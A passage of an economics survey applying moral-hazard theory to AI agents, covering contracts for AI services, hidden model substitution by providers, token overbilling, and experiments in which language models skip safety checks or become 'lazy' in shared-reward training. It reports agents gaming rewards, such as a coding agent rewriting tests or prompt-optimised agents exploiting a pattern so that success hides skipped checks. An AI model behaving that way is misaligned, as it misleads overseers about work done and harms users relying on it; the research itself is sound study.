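The experiment varied the audits but not how employees were treated, so it does not show that treating employees well can replace supervision. Someone who is generally conscientious may both avoid cheating and speak well of an employer, in which case better treatment would not make a dishonest colleague honest.

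Keeping the change secret allowed the experiment to isolate deterrence, because there was no announcement to offend the callers. The experiment therefore could not measure how often the resentment that Falk and Kosfeld found in the laboratory occurs in real jobs. Secrecy also makes it harder to interpret the callers who did not respond, because some may have been honest while others may not have noticed that the risk had changed.

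An employer cannot rely on this secrecy for long, because more callers may adjust their behavior as they learn how often the company catches false claims. The company would also have to set its audits for the callers who adjust, even if most do not, because it usually can't tell in advance who will.

### What output leaves unknown about effort

All these studies infer effort from something easier to count, and the count can change for other reasons. A doctor who earns more for each visit may work longer hours or give each patient less time. Both increase the number of visits, but only the first is clearly more effort. Gaynor and Gertler's model treats effort partly as time and attention given to the patient, which their data do not measure. A cashier may also scan faster by being less friendly to customers.

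Even an accurate measure of output does not separate the effects of effort from those of technology. In the medical survey, practices with more examination rooms had more visits per doctor. An extra room may save time, but it may also make hard work more rewarding and so lead the doctor to work harder. Gaynor and Pauly point out that estimates from observed behaviour combine these effects, so researchers cannot recover the production technology from them.

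Field studies also lack a first-best outcome for comparison. Nobody knows how much bread the bakery staff would have sold if they had put in the efficient amount of effort, so the 3% rise in sales might be most of the possible gain or only a small part of it. Field studies therefore cannot confirm or refute Holmström's theorem, but they can show whether people respond to incentives as his model assumes.

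Field and laboratory studies both find that people put in less effort when they share the proceeds. The evidence from cashiers suggests that laboratory experiments may overstate the problem, since Nalbantian and Schotter's participants could not see who was slacking.

Group bonuses failed in Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment but worked at Continental, and the difference in terms probably explains much of this. A participant who supplied full effort lost money if the group missed its target. A Continental employee who worked hard in a month when the company missed its target still received his normal wages and missed out only on a $65 bonus. A bonus that is small compared with regular pay gives people less reason to work, but also less reason to give up when colleagues let them down.

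The results on supervision differ too. Most of Nalbantian and Schotter's participants almost stopped working when checks became rarer, while many callers behaved the same under weaker audits. Participants could shirk by choosing a low number, which the game permitted, but callers who cheated had to tell the company falsely that a particular person had promised money. Some people will not tell that lie even if they expect to get away with it.

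## Whether the model's assumptions hold for AI agents

A cashier who scans faster both chooses the extra effort and bears the burden of it. With an AI agent, different parties may do these two things. Training shapes how thoroughly the agent works, someone else decides how much computing it may use, and a company or its customer pays the bill. Whether AI agents shirk therefore depends on which of these parties is meant.

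### Who the agent is

Suppose a firm uses an AI coding agent to fix a bug in its software. The "agent" of economic theory could be the provider, which runs the system and bears the computing cost. It could also be the deployed system, which someone has given limits on time, tools and spending, or the model inside that system, whose dispositions come from training. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token takes some computing.

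| | Provider | Deployed system | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What effort is | Running the better model with enough computing | Tokens spent, tools used and checks made | Reading the relevant files, testing the repair, admitting failure |
| Who pays for it | The provider, unless it bills by usage | Whoever pays for the computing | Nobody, though training may have penalised long answers |
| Who can see it | The provider | The provider, and the customer if it gets full logs | Anyone with full logs sees the steps, but not always whether they helped |

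The theory fits the AI provider best. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider can secretly answer a request with a cheaper model than the customer expects. It cites an investigation by Will Cai and colleagues, which concluded that customers can hardly detect the switch from the answers alone.

Providers sometimes economise on computing openly. In *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026), a provider sets a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens, which the model writes before its answer. If the customer can see a low default and raise it, the customer faces an ordinary choice between products. Moral hazard arises when the customer cannot tell how much computing went into the answer, or which model produced it.

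### Private costs and the response to pay

In Holmström's model, effort is costly to whoever chooses it. This is true of a provider on a fixed fee, since every extra token lowers its profit, but it is much less clear for the trained model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work but AI agents don't inherently dislike it. Designers could in principle choose rewards that prevent shirking, which would make monitoring unnecessary. Hadfield and Koh also warn that developers cannot be sure what a trained model is optimising.

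Training can also create something like an aversion to effort. If a developer subtracts a little reward for each token to keep answers short, the model may learn to skip a check that the customer would gladly have paid for. The customer then gets careless work, even though nobody is sparing themselves effort.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue for modelling AI agents as maximising money, specifically the payment they receive minus the cost of the task. Providers are typically companies that make this trade-off, and their agents are likely to make it too, either by design or because they absorb the provider's goals in training. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also say evidence is mounting that AI agents can understand and react to economic incentives. They accept that their assumption partly conflates the agents with the providers.

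Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that added an effort setting with a medium default. They interpret this as a gain in profit at users' expense, but the changes were also meant to make the system respond faster, which users value. People at the company chose the settings, so the episode is evidence about a provider's decisions and provides little evidence about whether the model itself pursues money.

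An older objection is that the difficulty lies in the agent's goals rather than its effort. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that designers cannot specify everything they want from an AI system, just as the parties to a contract cannot provide for every contingency. Employees fill the gaps with common sense and shared norms. An AI system may lack these, so even with full effort it can produce something nobody wanted. Today's agents handle vague instructions far better than the systems of 2019 did, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen still count this problem among the obstacles to delegating work to AI.

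Holmström's broad definition of moral hazard covers part of this objection, since the Wells Fargo managers who opened unwanted accounts were not idle either. But they knew the bank did not want those accounts, whereas an AI agent may be pursuing the goal it was given. In that case, stronger incentives do not help. If a coding agent earns credit for passing tests and can rewrite the tests, a larger reward only makes rewriting them more attractive.

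It is also unclear what paying an AI agent would mean. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that a reward is an incentive only if the principal can set it, it depends on verified results, and it enters into the agent's decisions. A bonus promised in the instructions usually does not meet these conditions. In Su's experiment with two language models, promising a bonus had no detectable effect on success, while extra computing raised success on the hardest tasks. That improvement does not show that the models responded to a reward, because extra computing can improve an answer whether or not it serves as a reward.

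### Penalties and reputations

Fines can deter a provider because it has money to lose. A large company could afford penalties that would bankrupt a worker, which makes schemes such as Mirrlees's rare, heavy fines more plausible. The contracts described below still rule out any payment from the provider to the customer. Economists usually make this assumption about workers without savings, and it may be too strict for a large company.

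An AI agent has nothing to forfeit. Hadfield and Koh consider giving AI agents legal personality, which would require them to hold assets that a court could seize. Seizing the assets would compensate the victim, but it would deter the agent only if the agent acted to protect its assets. Similarly, switching off a careless agent protects the customer from further mistakes, but the threat of being switched off may not make the agent more careful.

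Repeated dealings discourage abuse of trust only if the trusted party will still be there to suffer the consequences. A provider with a valuable brand has the kind of reputation Kreps described, though it can change the model behind the brand without telling anyone. A deployed agent may start each task with no memory of the last one, so each job is in effect its final job. Su models this by letting the discount factor depend on how far the agent's identity and memory persist, and sets it to zero if the principal replaces the agent. A self-interested agent without continuity would then abuse trust, as the man in Kreps's example does in a single encounter.

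Giving agents accounts and permanent memories could therefore help, but only if the agents act as though their future payoffs matter, as Su's model assumes they do. Even then, each agent's record must stay attached to it. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people have, and that they might erase or falsify their records. An operator could also abandon a bad record by starting the same model under a new name.

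### Logs, reruns and retraining

Holmström's theorem assumes that the members see only the team's output, but someone who runs a team of AI agents can log every message, tool call and token. If one agent should have checked a calculation and its log contains no check, the operator knows which agent skipped the work. By the informativeness principle, the log is worth using whenever it adds information about effort beyond what the output reveals. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies this in a team game by measuring separately whether an agent gathers information, whether it passes the information on, and whether its successor uses it.

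Logs do not fully remove the problem. A customer often gets them from the provider, who may be the one the customer needs to check. Logs also record activity, which may not be useful effort. An agent can write pages of repetitive reasoning that look like careful work. Similarly, Friday in Rahman's example could have played solitaire undetected.

The operator can also rerun a task without one agent's contribution, whereas a foreman cannot rerun a day's loading without one of the workers. In the two-person example where output is the sum of the efforts, this would reveal each member's contribution exactly. Paying each member for his own contribution would then achieve the first best and still balance the budget. But when the contributions depend on each other, the amounts measured this way can add up to more than the output. If two agents are both essential, removing either leaves nothing,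 so each appears to have produced the whole output.

The operator also needs many reruns because results vary by chance. If a team succeeds 60% of the time with a certain agent and 50% without it, the operator would need about 200 runs of each version before the expected difference in success rates was twice its standard error. If the task involves sending emails or spending money, the reruns have to take place in a simulation.

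Training changes the problem more deeply, because a developer can change what the agents pursue instead of paying them to overcome their reluctance. Under budget balance, a team cannot pay every member the full value of any extra output, but a training reward is not paid out of that output. A developer can therefore credit each of ten agents with the team's entire result, so Holmström's theorem does not rule out a single developer training a team to supply first-best effort.

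This works only if the reward measures what the developer wants and training can pick out each agent's small influence on a result that ten agents produced together. Hadfield and Koh cite research that questions whether language models have stable preferences that developers can steer. They also expect that humans may find AI teammates hard to control or coordinate with, even if nobody has a motive to shirk.

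The theorem applies again when several providers contribute agents to one project and share the fee. These providers are in much the same position as the two men at the truck, because the fee is real money, each provider pays for its own computing, and the customer may see only the finished work.

### Teams of identical copies

The test for Nash equilibrium is whether either agent would gain by changing its effort while the other's effort stays fixed. This is an odd test for two copies of the same model with the same instructions, because whatever leads one copy to slack is likely to affect the other too.

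Hadfield and Koh describe a more deliberate form of coordination, in which agents can read each other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can sustain cooperation even in a single encounter. Suppose both men at the truck send programs in their place, and each program works hard if the other is identical to it and slacks otherwise. If one man substitutes a lazier program, his partner's program slacks too, and the man who switched gets 30 instead of 35, so neither man gains by changing his program. Real agents can rarely be inspected this way, because many developers keep their models secret.

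Copies of an AI agent are less useful for monitoring each other. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies may make the same mistakes, so one may overlook an error for the same reason that the other made it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes using one provider's models to check work produced with another's, to make the reviews more independent. Comparing two copies' results also reveals little about shirking if both shirk in the same way.

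### A hidden choice of model

The hidden choice that matters most to a customer may be which model does the work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an agent that chooses both a model and how many tokens to use. The agent is a business that sells a specialised service using publicly available models, so it pays for the computing, as a provider does. The buyer sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share *α* of the result's value.

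With a given model, *x* tokens produce a quality of

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

*M* is the best quality the model can reach, and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. If each token costs *c* and we measure quality by its value to the buyer, we can derive the best share in four steps.

1. The agent keeps adding tokens until the last one earns only what it costs, so *αMk*e^(−*kx*) = *c*.
2. Let *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*). Then e^(−*kx*) = *τ*/*α*, and quality is *M*(1 − *τ*/*α*). If the share is *τ* or less, the agent spends no tokens at all.
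3. The buyer keeps (1 − *α*) of this quality, which equals *M*(1 + *τ* − *α* − *τ*/*α*).
4. A larger share improves quality but gives more of it away. The two effects balance when *τ*/*α*² = 1, so the best share is √*τ*.

Suppose the agent can choose between a weak model with *M* = 60 and *τ* = 0.01 and a strong one with *M* = 80 and *τ* = 0.04. The formula gives a share of 10% for the weak model and 20% for the strong one. If the buyer could require the strong model, she would offer 20% and keep 51.2.

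| Agent's share | Model used | Quality | Buyer keeps | Agent nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, if the buyer can dictate the model | Strong | 64.0 | 51.2 | 7.6 |
| 20%, if the choice is hidden | Weak | 57.0 | 45.6 | 9.6 |
| 38%, if the choice is hidden | Strong | 71.6 | 44.3 | 20.1 |
| 10%, if the choice is hidden | Weak | 54.0 | 48.6 | 4.0 |

When the buyer can't see which model the agent uses, an agent with a 20% share will choose the weak one, because it nets 9.6 that way and 7.6 with the strong one. The strong model becomes more profitable for the agent only when the share reaches about 38%. At that share the buyer would keep 44.3, so she does better to offer 10%, accept the weak model and keep 48.6.

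Secrecy lowers the buyer's payoff by 2.6 and the agent's by 3.6, so an honest agent would gain from a reliable way to prove which model it uses. The total loss is larger, at 13.9. Someone who owned the models and kept the whole value of the output would choose the strong model and create a surplus of 66.5, while the buyer and agent together get 52.6 under the 10% contract.

As in other single-agent problems without risk aversion, the agent could in theory pay the buyer a fixed sum for the whole value of the work. It would then choose the strong model and the efficient number of tokens. The sharing contract rules this out because the agent never pays the buyer. A large provider could afford the payment, but the buyer's benefit would have to be measurable, and she would have to give all of it to the provider.

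Hidden choice does no harm if the strong model also has the lower *τ*. A model may cost more per token but need so few tokens that it is more profitable at any share. Sreenivas and Larson found one such pair when they fitted their curves to small, publicly available models answering mathematics questions. They also found that some models use about a thousand tokens before they answer any question correctly. These tokens are in effect a fixed cost, which can make the agent keep to the cheaper model for longer.

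Sreenivas and Larson then let a learning algorithm choose models and token budgets for shares between 0 and 100%. It usually switched models within 10 to 15% of the predicted share. But for most model pairs, they had set the strong model's price so that a switching point would exist, so their results do not show how often actual prices create the problem. They also gave the algorithm the explicit goal of maximising the agent's profit, so the experiment cannot show whether a deployed AI agent would maximise money.

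### Inspecting only some of the answers

Sreenivas and Larson assume in their main model that measuring quality costs nothing. Saig and colleagues study a buyer who first gets a rough indication of quality and then decides whether to pay for a proper inspection.

Saig and colleagues illustrate this with recorded answers from three older OpenAI models to 805 prompts. The buyer can see for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. An inspection compares the answer with one from a reference model, and they assume that an answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins, and pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it.

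Under this contract, the provider does best by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The buyer keeps $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that does not decide case by case whether to inspect. Short answers deserve attention in this example because the cheaper GPT-4o mini tended to write longer ones. But the provider in the example can choose only which model to run. A real provider could also tell the cheap model to be brief, and the contract was not designed to account for that.

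Saig and colleagues also consider random inspection. Suppose an expensive model costs the provider 1 and produces an answer worth 2, while a cheap model costs nothing and produces a worthless answer. The buyer can tell them apart only by inspecting the answer, which costs her 1. If she always inspects, she pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, and gains nothing. If she inspects one answer in ten and pays 10 when she finds a good one, the provider still expects 1, but she spends an average of only 0.1 on inspection and keeps 0.9. Inspecting one answer in a thousand and paying 1,000 for a good one raises her average gain to 0.999.

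No contract is best in this case, because making inspections rarer and payments larger always saves a little more. The near-perfect contracts are impractical, like Mirrlees's heavy fines. Saig and colleagues propose two restrictions, either of which guarantees that a best contract exists.

- An inspection may only reduce the payment. In the example, a provider can then lose 10 in an inspection only if it would have received 10 without one. The buyer would have to pay 10 for every good answer, so random inspection no longer helps her.
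- The buyer cannot commit to how often she will inspect. She will then inspect at random only if she is equally willing to inspect or not, which limits the payments she can promise.

Random inspection never costs the buyer more than a fixed policy under these restrictions, and in some cases it costs her less.

### When the customer can leave at any time

Many customers pay for AI by the month or by the request and can stop at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that this can undermine contracts that would work for a fixed period. They use figures from a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of a set of coding tasks, at about 3.4 times the cost per task of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 50%. With the cost of one Sonnet attempt as the unit, three simple contracts fail.

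- The customer pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, but reaching a success costs 5.5 on average with Opus and 2 with Sonnet.
- The customer pays only if every task has succeeded, and leaves after the first failure. It never pays anything, so the provider runs the cheaper model.
- The customer pays a fixed amount per task. The provider's income does not depend on which model it runs, so it again chooses the cheaper one.

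Velasevic and colleagues propose that the customer make a single payment on leaving if the recorded results are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. With these success rates, the provider gets paid if at least about 56% of the tasks succeeded. They prove that a rule of this form makes the promised model the provider's best choice however the customer decides when to leave, and that it keeps the maximum payment as low as possible.

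That payment can still be large. If the customer leaves after the first success, the record reaches 56% only when the first attempt succeeds, which happens 61% of the time with Opus and 50% with Sonnet. Opus costs 3.5 more on average and raises the chance of payment by only 11 percentage points, so the payment must be about 32. A provider that honestly used Opus would receive on average about three and a half times its costs but go unpaid 39% of the time. A more lenient threshold would reduce this risk but require a larger payment.

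The customer also has to know how well both models perform. The leaderboard figures come from only 50 tasks, so a gap of 11 points is barely more than one standard error. Velasevic and colleagues offer a test that uses only a promised level of service and the record itself, though it can require a larger payment. They also find that deterring one cheap substitute may not deter another. On the leaderboard data, however, one contract aimed at a single substitute deterred all the other Claude models listed. Few individual customers have enough bargaining power to obtain such terms.

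### Paying by the token, by subscription or by result

Most AI services charge by the token or by subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that charging by the token rewards wordiness, while charging by subscription rewards lowering quality to save money.

Charging by the token can be very wasteful, as the invented strong model from the earlier example shows, with *M* = 80 and *τ* = 0.04. At the efficient number of tokens, quality is 76.8 and the computing costs 10.3. Doubling the tokens raises quality only to 79.9 and costs another 10.3. A provider that charges more than its cost for each token profits from the extra tokens, although the customer pays over three times what the added quality is worth.

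The customer may not even be able to check the number of tokens. In an example from Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, but the provider could report four and charge double. They propose charging by the character, which the customer can count. This would prevent the false count, but it would not remove the incentive to write at length or settle how to charge for reasoning that the customer never sees.

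Under a subscription, every token reduces the provider's profit, and the main restraint on using too few is that dissatisfied customers may leave. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that cannot raise its subscription price and slows its service instead. This is a hidden price increase, because some users give up and the provider no longer pays to serve them. In that model, slowing the service is no longer profitable once the provider loses more from a user giving up than it spends on computing a successful answer. If an attempt costs two cents and succeeds half the time, a successful answer costs four cents on average.

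Providers also restrict effort openly, by capping heavy use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found that subscriptions were the cheapest way to buy access, but that their usage caps determined how fast its agents could work.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, find that metered pricing is better for society when the extra computing it encourages is worth more than it costs, and that a fixed price is better when that computing is worth less. A hard mathematical problem may need reasoning that a provider on a fixed fee would cut short, whereas the same reasoning would be wasted on a simple factual question.

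Paying by result makes the provider bear the cost of wasted computing and gives it a reason to use a better model when that improves the outcome enough. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite guidance in which Amazon suggests paying an AI recruitment service for each candidate it screens successfully and each person hired. The customer then has to decide what counts as a success. A fee for each hire, for example, doesn't reward the provider for finding people who stay.

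Results may become easier to measure. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, expect that consultants who use AI internally will at first know even more than their clients about how the work was done. They expect the results to become more visible later, as AI agents become part of the clients' own operations.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying employees who supervise AI agents part of the value of verified work and fining them if an audit finds that they approved a faulty result. The expected fine should equal the damage. If a defect causes $1,000 of damage and audits catch one defect in ten, the fine has to be $10,000, which few employees could pay.

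Xu and colleagues also simulated the behaviour they want such pay to encourage. Language models acted as supervisors, instructed either to keep the agent working or to get a correct result cheaply. On a set of software repairs, the supervisors told to work cheaply used less than half as many tokens as the others, and their overall success rate was almost the same, at 48% compared with 49%. But on the hardest repairs, their success rate was 25%, compared with 40% for the others. Because the instructions prescribed the behaviour, the simulation does not show how anyone would respond to the pay.

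The fall on hard tasks points to a weakness in the measure they recommend, verified success per unit of computing cost. Suppose the first $10 of computing produces $50 of value and the next $10 produces another $20. The second $10 is worth spending, but it lowers the average return per dollar from $5 to $3.50, so an agent rewarded for that ratio would stop after the first $10.

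## Tests of AI agents and observations of systems in use

Contract models for AI services assume someone weighs the quality of the work against its cost. Experiments can test whether a language model does this itself when its work mainly benefits another agent. To test this, Dane Malenfant, a computer scientist at McGill University, turned Holmström's problem into a text game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (July 2026).

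### Paying to warn another agent

Two agents each have a case with four options. The value of each option is visible, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In one of Malenfant's examples, the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8.

Each agent first chooses whether to answer an easy question for a local reward of 0.35, or to give up that reward plus a query cost, normally 0.10, to uncover the hazard in the other agent's case. An agent that uncovers the hazard can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, each agent picks an option from its own case. A correct pick earns 0.15, and if both picks are correct, each agent gets another 0.50.

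The table gives one agent's payoff, assuming that agents pass on and use what they learn, and that an agent that has not been warned picks the unsafe option.

| | The other agent pays | The other agent keeps its local reward |
|---|---|---|
| This agent pays | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| This agent keeps its local reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The team reward works like the group bonus, because both agents lose it if either picks wrongly. Both paying is an equilibrium, but so is neither paying. An agent gains by paying only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will. At query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the agents are like the two men at the truck. Both would be better off if both paid, but each does better by keeping the local reward, whatever the other does.

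In his main test of incentives, Malenfant removed the uncertainty about the partner by using a scripted one that always paid and passed on its warning. He then varied the query cost *k* and the tested agent's share *α* of the total team reward of 1.00. The predicted boundary follows in three steps.

1. If the agent pays, the team succeeds. The agent receives 0.15 for its own pick and *α* from the team reward, and bears the cost *k*.
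2. If it keeps the local reward, the team fails. The agent receives 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50.
3. Paying is therefore better for the agent if 0.15 + *α* − *k* is more than 0.50, which means that *α* must be more than 0.35 + *k*.

At a query cost of 0.20, for example, an agent needs more than 55% of the team reward to gain from paying, so an equal split is not enough. The pair as a whole still gains, because paying brings in 1.00 of team reward and 0.15 for the partner's correct pick, and uses up only 0.55.

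Malenfant tested five advanced models at nine query costs from 0 to 0.40, with 3,015 decisions for each model. The table shows how often each model paid the query cost.

| Model | All cases where paying was a private loss | Loss of 0.05 | No gain or loss | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
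| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

For the first three models, Malenfant estimated the share at which each model pays half the time. His estimates differed from the predicted boundary by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. These gaps are too small to rank the models, because the shares he tested near the boundary were 0.05 apart. Nemotron's estimates lie above the prediction mainly because the model nearly always kept the local reward when both choices paid the same.

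Opus switched sharply at the boundary, but elsewhere it oddly paid more often when the loss was larger. It paid in 14.8% of the cases where paying lost 0.05 and in 46.3% of losing cases overall. An agent that put some fixed value on its partner's safety would pay more often when the loss was smaller.

Fable paid in nearly every losing case, although it answered all 1,005 questions about the payoffs correctly. In one typical explanation, it acknowledged that the local reward paid 0.05 more but said, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Such explanations may not reveal what caused the choice, and the prompt's request for a safety or format check alongside the payoff comparison may have encouraged them.

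The prompt told the models to go by their private payoff and showed them the two amounts, so a model could track the boundary just by following instructions and comparing two numbers. Sol and Nemotron did this, whereas Fable and often Muse put the other agent's safety ahead of the instruction. The test gives little reason to think that Sol would neglect a colleague if nobody had told it to maximise its own payoff. The evidence also comes from a single preprint, and an agent at work seldom knows in advance exactly how much effort a check will take or whom it will save.

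### Playing without a script

Malenfant also ran the whole game without scripted partners, and some models behaved differently. Sol, which had never paid at a private loss in the scripted test, paid 80% of the time at a query cost of 0.25, where a selfish agent would keep the local reward. It stopped paying almost entirely only when the cost was high enough that cooperation left both agents worse off, paying 4.4% of the time at 0.40. One possible reason is that copies of a model can expect to make the same choice, so the relevant comparison is between both paying and neither paying.

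Fable showed the opposite pattern. It paid 55.6% of the time when queries were free, 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40, and its teams failed at every cost. About half of its agents also broke the game's required answer format, so some of the failures were unrelated to willingness to pay. In the scripted test, Fable knew that its payment would save the other agent, whereas without the script the payment could be wasted if the other agent ignored the warning. A model's generosity in one version of the game was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

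Larger groups make paying riskier, because one wrong pick loses the team reward for everyone. In a group of ten, an agent that treats the others' choices as independent has to be about 98.8% sure that each of them will pay before paying is worthwhile. Opus paid 90% of the time in pairs and 14.7% of the time in groups of ten, a change in the direction the theory predicts. Sol still paid 96% of the time in groups of ten, and nearly a third of its teams failed. At a 96% rate, all nine colleagues pay in only about 69% of games, so a selfish agent would have stopped paying.

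Malenfant describes a 2025 experiment by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu in which language models acted as principals and offered contracts to other language models. The principals preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements that relied on trust, and behaviour moved closer to the theoretical equilibrium when the models deliberated more.

### Success without checking

Prompt optimisation improves a model's results by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. In GEPA, the method Malenfant used, the model reviews its own scored attempts and proposes new instructions. This raised Muse's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which Muse paid to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

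In the cases Malenfant used, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. Nobody told the models this, but three runs with Muse all produced the same rule of avoiding the most valuable option and taking the next one down. Agents that follow this rule can keep both local rewards and still pick correctly, so each can earn 1.00, compared with 0.55 if both give up reward to check.

Malenfant then kept the new instructions and changed the pattern. Muse's team success rate dropped to 12.5% when an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, and to zero when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. With the original instructions, the rates in the same two kinds of game were 89.1% and 100%.

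Checking wasted money while the pattern held, so it would be harsh to call this shirking. But the success rate did not show that the agents had stopped checking. Three optimisation runs with Opus each reached 100% success, so an operator who looked only at results would have had no reason to prefer one over the others. Yet the instructions from one run made Opus check every time, and those from the other two made it check almost never. When the pattern changed, Opus still succeeded every time with the first set of instructions but failed with the other two, as Muse had.

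Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on groups of cases that look identical but have different hidden hazards, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It credits a check only if the whole game goes better with it than without it. Muse and Opus then checked and succeeded every time, whichever pattern applied. They also kept making useless checks. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, checking improved the outcome in 7.3% of Muse's opportunities and in none of Opus's.

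### Agents that stop contributing during training

Agents can also leave the work to others when effort costs them nothing. Developers often train several agents together and reward them all for the joint result. In 2017 Peter Sunehag and colleagues described how one of these agents can become "lazy". Once one agent has learned something useful, another agent's experiments tend to disrupt it and lower the joint reward, so training discourages the second agent from trying. For example, in a two-player football team rewarded for goals, the weaker shooter may learn never to shoot.

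The underlying difficulty is working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result, a problem called credit assignment. Sunehag and colleagues addressed it by training the system to express the team's expected reward as a sum of values, one for each agent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that when language models take turns on mathematics problems, one can become lazy and contribute little. In ReMA, the system they studied, a planning agent sets out the approach and a reasoning agent does the detailed work. Training rewards only the final answer and credits every turn equally. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. The researchers confirmed this decline in contribution by hiding a turn from the model and measuring how much its next output changed.

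Neither agent could have gained by leaving the work to the other, since they shared one reward and were the same model with different instructions. The harm was also small, with accuracy on a 500-problem test falling from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula that divides the credit for an attempt by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts start in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in four turns and the other in eight. Each turn has a weight of one quarter in the shorter attempt and one eighth in the longer one, so training reinforces the shorter attempt's opening twice as strongly. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter.

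They say that this bias favours short attempts even when the answer is wrong. Their formula seems to imply the reverse for wrong answers, because giving short attempts a larger weight also makes their penalty larger. If so, the bias towards laziness comes from successful attempts.

Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward a turn for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar turns in other attempts, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Accuracy then reached 78.4%, with 20 more problems solved than after the original training. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a convincing mistake also changes what follows. The reward for a correct final answer is therefore still necessary.

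Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise see credit assignment as the main obstacle when teams of language-model agents learn to coordinate. An agent can learn little from the team's overall result about which of its own actions helped, so *LangMARL* gives each agent separate feedback in words.

Lazy agents and selfish agents can look the same and still need different remedies. A larger shared reward gives a selfish agent more reason to work, but it doesn't fix laziness that arises because it is unclear during training which agents contributed.

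### People who check less beside a machine

Human effort can also fall when a machine shares the work. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of them.

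Both groups searched almost the whole surface of each board, took their time, and rated their own effort as high. A supervisor timing them would probably not have noticed any slacking, and the participants may not have noticed it themselves. Their attention seems to have fallen, and attention is about as hard to observe as any form of effort.

A reliable machine also weakens an inspector's financial reason to check. Suppose one board in ten has a defect, a missed defect costs the inspector 20, and a careful search costs him 1 and always finds the defect. If he works alone, searching saves him 2 on average. If a machine catches 95% of defects first, searching saves him only 0.10, which is less than it costs him, so he stops. But if a missed defect costs the firm 1,000, his search would still save the firm 5 on average.

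Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). Recruiters who used a better algorithm spent less time on applications and judged them less accurately than those who used a worse one. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. These answers are self-reported, and people may also be more confident in the AI on tasks that need little thought.

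### Whether customers get what they pay for

Outside the laboratory, the provider is the clearest candidate for hidden effort. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin audited 31 commercial services by comparing their answers with those of the original Llama models, which Meta had released openly. They found detectable differences in 11 of them. This does not prove that any provider meant to deceive its customers, since a provider may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply or changed a setting without realising that it mattered.

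That kind of audit needs a reference copy of the model, which customers don't have when the model is secret. Will Cai and colleagues found substitution hard to detect from answers alone. They also considered providers that try to evade an audit, for example by using the cheaper model for only some requests. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word reveal more than its text does, but providers often withhold them. Secure hardware that certifies which model is running would be a stronger safeguard, though the provider would have to install it.

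Velasevic and colleagues consider drops in the quality of AI services well documented, but they say only that it is not hard to believe that providers strategically exploit their customers.

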